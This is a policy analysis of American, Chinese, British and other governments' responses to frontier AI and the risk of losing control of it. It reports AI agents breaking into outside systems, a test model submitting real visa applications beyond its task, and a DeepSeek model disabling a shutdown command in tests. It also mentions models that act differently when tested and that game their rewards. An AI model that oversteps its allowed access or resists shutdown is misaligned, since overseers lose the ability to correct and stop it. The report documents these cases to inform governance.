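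Pressure for an AI race was already building. In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AI with superhuman abilities before rivals did. The following March the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project". Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes how leading AI companies appealed to this pressure in letters to the administration, asking for less red tape, investment in AI facilities and wider federal use of their models to keep the United States ahead of China. OpenAI warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data while American ones could not train on copyrighted work. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on AI hardware.

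On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan called for removing regulations that held AI back and for using AI much more widely in government. According to MeriTalk's *Fed Chief AI Officers Council Emerges as Key Action Plan Coordinator*, every federal employee whose work could benefit from advanced language models was to have access to them. This was close to what the companies had asked for, though their lobbying may not have been the reason, since Trump had opposed Biden's rules before their letters arrived and the White House received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan. The plan also recommended research into how AI models work internally and how to control them, but this was a small part of a document about growth and competition.

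The administration did not always put rivalry with China ahead of a company's interests. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. Also in December, Trump signed an order intended to protect AI companies from differing state laws.

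### Mythos and the June order

The administration changed its approach to frontier AI in the spring of 2026 because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to the model. Officials apparently had one safety concern, that the wrong people would misuse the model's hacking skills, and one practical concern, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

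Seeing what Mythos could do seems to have persuaded officials where years of argument from AI companies and researchers had not. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, were testing Mythos themselves and were reportedly impressed by how quickly it searched for security flaws. Anthropic's warnings are unlikely to explain this reaction, because relations between the company and the administration were terrible. The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Dario Amodei "an ideological lunatic" that same week.

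The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also described the danger as misuse. He said the "ultimate threat" was somebody using AI and biological data to create something ten times worse than Covid. He also said that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over". Neither remark concerned an AI system acting against its own developers.

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, objected that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no set thresholds for doing so, though he did not oppose the government having a say over Mythos. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relations with the government. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

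An executive order was meant to formalise this. Trump postponed it on 21 May after executives objected, then signed it on 2 June. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of military and civilian networks and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could find and fix software flaws. He also ordered a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine powerful models before release. One clause rules out using that part of the order to create a mandatory licence. The clause suited the industry, but that does not show that it was included because executives objected.

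The order does not mention loss of control. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, based on their hacking abilities. A model that was good at deceiving its developers but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. The section on crime is aimed at people who use AI to break into computers. It does not specify what should happen to a company whose agent breaks in against the company's wishes, as OpenAI's had begun doing by that summer.

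The June order also contained little new money. Trump asked the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes could fund AI tools for finding software flaws, and he told the federal personnel office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. Officials finished the framework for the model reviews by the deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but as they prepared to brief the companies, they would not say whether the public would ever see it.

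### The Accord and the new name

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents became public over the summer. In September Amodei published his essay warning about loss of control and urging the industry to pace the development of new models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed him, and some industry leaders asked Washington for federal regulation. Trump was unmoved in public, repeatedly calling warnings about AI a "hoax" and blaming "negative forces" for raising them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

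On 29 September he nevertheless invited AI executives to lunch at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. The six company signatories were Musk, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Huang. They promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards.

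The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their AI systems were working as their designers intended, and promised to try to ensure that their tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second promise comes very close to describing misalignment. It is hard to read as a response to criminals or China, because their hacking is deliberate. It is the clearest sign that the behaviour of the agents themselves had begun to shape federal policy.

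Politics probably mattered too. The lunch took place five weeks before the midterm elections, and data centres, which use large amounts of electricity to run AI, had become unpopular across the country. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that frustration over them was already affecting midterm races. An agreement that let the president show concern without supporting regulation had obvious appeal, but there is no direct evidence of how much the election influenced him.

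The Accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force, though Trump calls it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, however, reported that Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI.

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their official communications where the law allows. The stated reason is that the old term no longer adequately describes what the technology can do. The order is evidence of Trump's personal interest in AI, but it has no bearing on whether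 anyone can control the technology.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is meant to organise the government's AI work so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump also said the technology would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. The Force reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

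Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. There are three vice-chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department

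The members include Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles. They are joined from outside the government's regular ranks by Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Such senior members could get a lot done if they agreed, but *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says the Force must reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

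The Force took its first action before it had formally met. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one on a department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and said its systems had never been compromised. The Force's leaders then told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. They warned that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

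This was a nearly harmless case of misalignment that involved neither misuse nor China, so the Force began with the kind of problem that earlier federal policy had left out. But its leaders did not cite any law that would let them punish a company for failing to disclose such a case, and they knew about the visa applications only because Anthropic had disclosed them voluntarily.

The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that runs for 120 days, until 12 February 2027. The White House can extend that period or hand the work to an agency. By the end of the period, the Force is supposed to report to Trump on the risks and opportunities of AI. The subjects listed in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. According to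 Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the charter leaves industry as the main manager of AI's risks and directs the Force to look for improvements within the government's existing powers. It also raises the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to report break-ins, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards, which would be a real change if Congress agreed to it.

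Officials divided up the work at the meeting. Michael is to design a system for companies to warn the government of incidents, Kupor is responsible for critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads on law enforcement. Clayton is to oversee the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary advice for companies on preparing for incidents while training AI models. Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a body to write their own safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

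The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of AI's risks, with Sacks in charge. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last is the most promising for anyone worried about loss of control, but the phrase is vague. It could cover agents that escape their developers' supervision, or only which company pays when something goes wrong. Sacks has already served as this administration's AI czar, so his selection will worry those who wanted an independent assessment.

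The Force's budget, staffing and exact powers are unknown, and its four leaders all have other large jobs. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that, according to Clayton, the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so the Force's threats depend on those agencies' existing powers. The FTC could perhaps act against a company that publicly broke its promises under the Accord, because it already polices deceptive business practices. AI clearly has the president's personal attention, but the Force has not yet received any publicly known funding or new legal authority to address the danger of losing control of AI.

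### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its stated aim is to protect America's lead in AI against "misuse" by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. National Law Review describes six tasks, including coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on prosecutions. The new task force also takes over the work of one that the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws.

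All of the wrongdoers in the memorandum are people, companies or states. Proving a crime usually requires proving intent, and no one at OpenAI or Anthropic intended the summer's break-ins. The planned guidance will also cover how to judge companies' compliance measures, which might eventually affect a developer that failed to supervise its agents, although the body was not designed for that purpose.

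The memorandum could also slow prosecutors down. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before opening an AI investigation and again before bringing charges or settling. National Law Review points out that this gives companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

### What the midterms changed

On 3 November the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Few politicians will ignore that figure, but it is weak evidence that voters worry about misalignment. The question put AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about electricity bills would give the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI. The poll also doesn't show which policies voters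 wanted. Nor does it show whether AI changed any votes, since people leaving a polling station may well call many issues important.

Other reporting suggests a mixture of worries. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that opposition to data centres was linked to rising electricity costs, and that fears of mass job losses and of people losing control of AI had largely overshadowed its promised benefits. In October, apparently with these worries in mind, Kupor urged technology companies to deal with their data centres' demands for power and water instead of debating whether the problem would solve itself.

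The election gives Democrats control of congressional committees in January, which will let them subpoena documents and testimony. The party plans to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, along with chip exports and the use of AI for surveillance, but it has not decided who will lead the investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, left open the possibility of a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

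Passing laws will be harder than holding hearings. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. They also lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, so any AI law will need Republican support. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, shows that there is some. Its members want to help write AI bills and to assess the causes of AI malfunctions.

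The states may act before Congress does. Democrats won six governorships from Republicans, which gives them 30, and they won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general can sue companies without waiting for Congress, as California has done over OpenAI's agents. But many of the winning candidates campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, so they may use their powers on those issues instead.

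### The first deadlines

On 3 December members of the Force met the Accord's signatories and agreed on deadlines. By the end of the month each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is following the Accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that the models do not get into systems unexpectedly.

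This language is notable because the administration's June order did not mention the subject. The companies will still write the standards and choose the auditors, and the deadline for the auditors is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The White House has not named a penalty for missing a deadline.

AI's hacking skills continued to take up some of officials' attention. AI companies had made discoveries that could weaken some of the encryption that protects data, and the White House said at the same meeting that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". But the government still joined Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in urging a rapid move to stronger encryption, according to *AI #197*, an issue of TheZvi's weekly AI newsletter. In November, Washington had also adopted a national policy on screening orders for synthetic genetic material, to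 guard against people who might make a biological weapon. Stronger encryption and screening are both sensible precautions, but neither would restrain a misaligned agent.

### The argument over voluntary rules

Clayton gives the administration's main reason for its approach: "The risk of not being first is high." He thinks falling behind increases the dangers from America's adversaries, including ones nobody has yet identified, and that leading makes them easier to deal with. Kupor adds that there is "no magical kill switch", because rivals would carry on if the United States slowed down. But he does not want to take companies' word for their safety, and has suggested that independent auditors report to company boards while officials can still check compliance. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, as he says they did in finance.

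Clayton's argument is reasonable for attacks by foreign governments, where having the better technology helps the defender, but it is much weaker for misalignment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal came from OpenAI, a leading American developer, and America's lead did not prevent the break-ins. Kupor is right that an American slowdown would not stop China, but requiring developers to report incidents or submit to an audit need not slow them down much.

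Democratic critics say a task force is no substitute for rules the government can enforce. Representative Josh Gottheimer has questioned whether the Force will produce real protections or just a public-relations exercise. It is too early to tell, because the Force's report isn't due until February and the Accord's first deadlines have not yet passed. Representative Lori Trahan makes a stronger objection, that the Force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Trump was able to cancel Biden's safety order on his first day because it was only an executive order, and the next president could disband the Force or drop the Accord just as quickly.

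## How China's leadership ranks AI and its dangers

When the leaders of China's Communist Party set a priority, officials at every level have to show that they are carrying it out. Such a priority is harder to reverse than an American executive order, but also harder to interpret, because the leaders speak in general terms and publish little of their reasoning. Xi Jinping's priorities for AI are still fairly clear. He wants it used throughout the economy, built on Chinese chips and software, and kept under the Party's authority. In 2026 he also began to warn about loss of control, though specialists disagree about whether he means the same thing by it as AI researchers do.

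### From the Politburo to the provinces

The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, holds occasional study sessions at which an expert gives a talk and Xi then speaks. The topics can signal what the leadership considers important, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation of one official summary. In April 2025 the topic was AI, for the first time since 2018. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi stressed achieving superiority in AI and improving Chinese chips and software, and also called for new laws and monitoring of risks. The consultancy Trivium China calculates in *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) that about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have dealt with technology, up from around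 15% between 2018 and 2023.

Party commissions bring ministries together under a senior leader, as Zhou Enlai's commission once did for the atomic bomb. Xi chairs the one for cyberspace, and its office, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is the country's main AI regulator. Another commission has overseen science and technology since 2023. Coordination is evidently still a worry. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, a speech to the Politburo about industries of the future, Xi (2026) told officials to stop departments from issuing separate policies and scattering their efforts.

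The government then turns the leaders' wishes into plans. Premier Li Qiang held a study session on AI for his cabinet on 11 February 2026, twelve days after Xi's speech, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). A month later the legislature adopted a new five-year plan, which guides budgets, regulation and officials' incentives until 2030.

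Provincial leaders compete to carry out these plans. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how they scrambled after the April 2025 session to show that they shared Xi's priorities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. A provincial leader can do well on the first three by attracting AI companies. Loss of control over AI would count only under social stability, and probably only after something had gone publicly wrong.

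In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), an English translation of his January speech, Xi warns local governments against blindly "following the trend" and recklessly "burning money" in this competition.

### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The initiative set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, but no comparable target for how capable China's best models should become.

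Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and tests AI safety, writes in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the plan largely carries AI Plus forward, with many nearly identical passages. It says the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of research, while the new one focuses on putting it to use. The uses listed in Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, include power system regulation, crop breeding, companionship apps, diagnosis in local clinics and public security. The planners also want more computing power and have ordered feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". Zheng Shanjie, who heads the state planning agency, cited a projection that the output of AI-related industries will exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

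Only one clause mentions general-purpose AI. In Euclera's translation, Beijing will encourage work on agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese text is less emphatic because it has no word for "actively".

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is also ambiguous. It can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in English usually suggests AI that matches people at most mental work, or simply AI with many uses. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) treats it as AGI and calls the Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention it. In the LessWrong forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant objected that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was the better translation.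 Someone replied that a five-year plan matters more because its priorities usually feed into the criteria for promotion.

Concordia AI considers the clause deliberately cautious, since "exploring pathways" implies neither an early date nor confidence in any one method. That seems right whichever translation is used. The planners also set no target, so officials cannot be assessed against one when they are considered for promotion.

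### Racing to build it or spreading it around

Many American politicians believe Beijing is racing to build human-level AI, and some evidence supports them. Xi called AI "epoch-making" at a meeting with ministers in January, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human* (2026). MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the Plan pledges "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid to lead the world in AI and other advanced fields. The very large computing clusters, if China builds them, would be suited to training frontier AI.

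The "extraordinary measures" are weaker evidence than they seem. In his January speech, Xi used the phrase about "chokepoint" technologies, which foreign suppliers can withhold. The Party's October 2025 proposals for the Plan apply it to a list of fields that includes chips, machine tools and basic software but not AI itself. Better chips would help Chinese companies train stronger models, so the measures could serve an AI race, but they would equally serve a country that feared losing access to foreign technology.

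Several specialists on Chinese policy think Beijing is mainly spreading AI through industry. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing puts broad use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* argues that after ChatGPT, the government chose to widen access to computing power and data instead of backing "handpicked AGI champions". Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes the Plan's tone as "remarkably subdued" for a country that had seven of the 28 smartest language models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) contrasts AI Plus with a "state weapons complex" and adds that a heavy-handed takeover of the labs could drive away the engineers Beijing needs.

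In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati also emphasises self-reliance and the spread of AI, but she thinks Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Beijing is committed to spreading AI.

This second view fits the published record better. AI Plus has numerical targets and officials whose careers depend on results, while general AI is mentioned only in a clause with no date. By the test applied to earlier state programmes, China has set deadlines for using AI but none for reaching a particular capability. A secret AI project would not appear in a five-year plan, just as Mao's government did not announce its bomb programme in 1955. But training frontier AI takes many chips and well-known researchers, which would be hard to hide, and nobody has produced public evidence of such a project.

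Chinese companies may pursue AGI without government orders. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, is moving toward models that handle more than text because it considers this a prerequisite for AGI. Chinese developers generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. This definition is more modest than the godlike systems in some American forecasts, but an AI system that could do most human work would still be dangerous if nobody could correct it. Chinese companies could build such a system without their government ever having declared a race.

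### What Xi means by control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so official statements about AI are easy to misread. For years, leaders said that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and "controllable". Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control of the technology, and were not very concerned with how the systems behaved.

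Xi went further in 2026. In a January speech to the Politburo about future industries in general, he told officials to prepare for new risks such as *jishu shikong*, technology getting out of control. The official summary mentioned only "related risks", and the phrase became public months later, when the Party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech. In July, at the Shanghai conference, he applied the idea specifically to AI, calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026). The Chinese sentence is stronger than the official English, saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly these measures have to improve.

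In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati says Xi's speech contained his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically, but she doubts that it shows concern about misalignment. Xi spoke of "inherent" risks, which could mean flaws in the models' design. But an essay published the day before in the Party's leading theory journal gave human control a wider meaning, which included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

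In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI. Officials thought the dangers of Chinese models were distant while those models lagged. Lu argues that Beijing takes safety more seriously now that the models are close to the frontier, and that it also has more to gain from appearing to, because it wants foreign customers and influence.

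Both motives are probably at work. The July speech is weak evidence of conviction, since Xi was also presenting a new China-led AI organisation to a foreign audience. The January remark is better evidence, because he made it in a closed meeting and the authorities left it out of the first public account. Yu Xiaohui, the expert who briefed the Politburo that day, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Eleven days later the academy added deception and loss of control to its standard safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Nothing shows the two events are connected, but the concern had clearly reached a body the leadership consults.

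Xi has not suggested slowing down. In July he said he wanted AI to gallop like a fine steed "with both speed and stability". State media sometimes print a more cautious view. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is "better slow than sorry".

### The Framework, emergency plans and the Association

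The fullest official treatment of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee published version 2.0 in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. This version sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and secondary effects on society. Xi later used the first and last of these terms in Shanghai. The Framework considers the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control, and it lists preventing loss of control among its principles.

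The Framework has no legal force of its own, and China Daily describes it as "structured guidance", but officials keep returning to AI's dangers. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that in September 2026 the regulator flagged loss of control and AI's biological dangers, and that version 3.0 of the Framework appeared the same month. A standards report on agents, covered in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, deals mostly with more immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Its proposals include limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

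Other standards labelled "AI safety" have a different purpose. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a set that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 and found that they wrote the Party's control of information into the rules for AI. Teaching a model to avoid forbidden subjects does not make it easier to shut down, even if the developer spends a great deal on it.

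AI has also entered emergency planning. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found references to AI safety in high-level government plans for public safety and emergencies in early 2025. The five-year plan adds a system of "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" for AI, but the only dangers mentioned nearby are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for several departments to set up a joint AI emergency mechanism and hold regular drills, which suggests he thought the existing arrangements were inadequate.

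The China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025, is China's nominal counterpart to a Western AI security institute. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They are well connected and have credibly claimed the government's support, though the exact relationship is unclear. The Association gives foreign experts a point of contact, but it has no known power to require a developer to hand over a model.

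### What is binding

| Measure | Who has to comply | What it covers on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment of public AI services | Companies that serve the public | Very little; the focus is on content |
| 2025 changes to the Cybersecurity Law | Mainly the state | Monitoring of AI risks in general |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Officials | Warning and emergency systems for AI risks in general |
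| Safety Governance Framework | Nobody | Describes the danger and suggests remedies |
| Safety commitments by 17 companies | Nobody | General promises on testing and research |
| Xi's speeches | Officials, in practice | AI to stay under human control; measures against losing it |

The official texts that deal most directly with loss of control therefore bind companies least. China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, also exempt organisations that develop or use a system without offering it to the public in China. They would not apply if a Chinese company's agents broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, though laws against hacking might.

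Xi's words may still lead to firmer measures, because regulators treat them as instructions. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. A general AI law looks further off. In March the legislature's leaders promised only to strengthen "legislative research", and Concordia AI did not think a comprehensive law was imminent.

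China has given up little for the sake of controlling AI. The clearest thing it could give up is openness, since Chinese developers publish many of their best models and cannot recall them afterwards. Beijing introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI says they do not mean the end of openly published models. The motive for the controls is also uncertain. When reports of such controls first appeared, Arcesati could not tell whether officials feared misaligned models or the loss of Chinese know-how. An export ban would also do nothing about a model that misbehaved inside China.

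### What developers disclose and what testers find

Graylin and colleagues found in July that Chinese developers generally treated safety as complying with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Regulators were mostly interested in political content. Some of this may be changing. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, by October ByteDance had a new safety department and DeepSeek was working on ways to stop agents from gaming their rewards.

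The companies disclose so little that outsiders can't easily check. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in an article carried by Khaleej Times, that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". The unintended browsing by Tencent's agents came to light only through outsiders. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. If so, the case resembles those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

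Developers may do safety work without publicising it. Fangcun AI, a start-up that came out of Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's latest lightweight model and found a "clear safety improvement" over earlier ones. Its chief executive, Xiaojian Li, said DeepSeek was putting much more effort into alignment without announcing it. But in some runs, when testers warned the model that it would be shut down and gave it no clear instructions on how to respond, the model disabled the shutdown command and kept working.

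That is a small example of what Xi wants to prevent. It happened in a test, and the model may have treated the shutdown as another obstacle to finishing its task, in which case a clear instruction might have solved the problem. But people who need to stop an agent quickly can't count on having given it the right instruction beforehand. Li also warns that advanced models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so the results could be too favourable. Fangcun is one of the few independent testers in China. Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring, reported in May that the models it follows were becoming better protected against misuse but no better protected against loss of control.

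Officials may believe that the danger is some way off. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Some insiders told AFP that Chinese models were not yet sophisticated enough to cause alarm. Chan disagreed, saying some could already "cause some real trouble". Qi Xiangdong also disagreed. He warned at the March political meetings that AI might escape human control, though he chairs a cybersecurity company and called for more AI in cyber defence.

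The relaxed view is reasonable for the most extreme dangers, such as the botnet Amodei imagined, because Chinese models still trail American ones. It is much less convincing for break-ins like those of 2026, some of which took only basic techniques. An agent needs only moderate skill, an internet connection and careless supervision to carry out such a break-in, and Chinese models are already skilled enough. AI Plus also commits officials to putting agents almost everywhere by 2030.

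## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and other governments have placed themselves

American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier AI, so other governments are mostly responding to systems they can't design, schedule or switch off. The United Kingdom is a partial exception because Google runs much of its AI research from London, but Google is an American company and still decides what to train and release there.

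A government in this position can set conditions for developers that want to sell in its market. It can test models, though without a law it depends on developers to hand them over. It can buy computing capacity so that its scientists and companies have something to fall back on if foreign suppliers cut them off, but the best chips are mostly American designs. It can also ally with a leader, usually the United States, and offer land, electricity or investment in return for access. Or it can specialise in something the developers need. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

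Most governments combine several of these options, but only regulation and testing deal directly with misalignment. Chips, alliances and specialities mainly secure a country's supply of AI or its share of the profits.

| | Stated priority | Main instrument | Do its official texts name loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Growth and better public services | Voluntary testing by AISI | Yes, in security and scenario papers |
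| European Union | Trustworthy AI, less dependence on foreign technology | The AI Act | Yes, in the Act's Code of Practice |
| South Korea | A place among the top three AI powers | Domestic chips and models | Yes, in the remit of its AI security institute |
| Japan | Being the easiest country in which to develop and use AI | A law without penalties | Not in that law |
| India | Wide access to AI | Subsidised computing | Yes, in voluntary guidelines |
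| Gulf states | Becoming a hub for AI computing | Data centres with American partners | The United Arab Emirates' AI charter asks only for human oversight |
| Australia | AI "in Australia's interests" | A planned regulator | A planned reporting duty names "misaligned behavior" |

The last column leaves out the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentions unintended problems of control and which all these governments signed (among the Gulf states, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). Naming the danger commits a government to very little. India names it in voluntary guidelines, while Australia's planned duty would carry penalties but does not name it.

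### Britain's early warning and missing law

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, addressed AI's dangers himself in a speech before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. City AM's *No10*, a preview of the speech, said he would promise honesty about "new dangers and new fears" and also talk up economic growth. DSIT, the science and technology ministry, published a discussion paper for the summit that pointed to misuse, social harms and loss of control, but said the paper was not government policy. That autumn the government also founded the testing body now called AISI, before any other country had one.

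The security services took up the subject in October 2025, when Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, used his annual threat update to raise possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library quotes him as adding that he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios. His warning was striking because intelligence chiefs normally talk about hostile states and terrorists, not dangers with no human enemy behind them.

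Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025, however, Keir Starmer's government adopted an AI plan centred on growth, which aimed to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. A month later the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government also sought American investment and signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025. Washington suspended the agreement three months later over a trade dispute. By the autumn of 2026 ministers still had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

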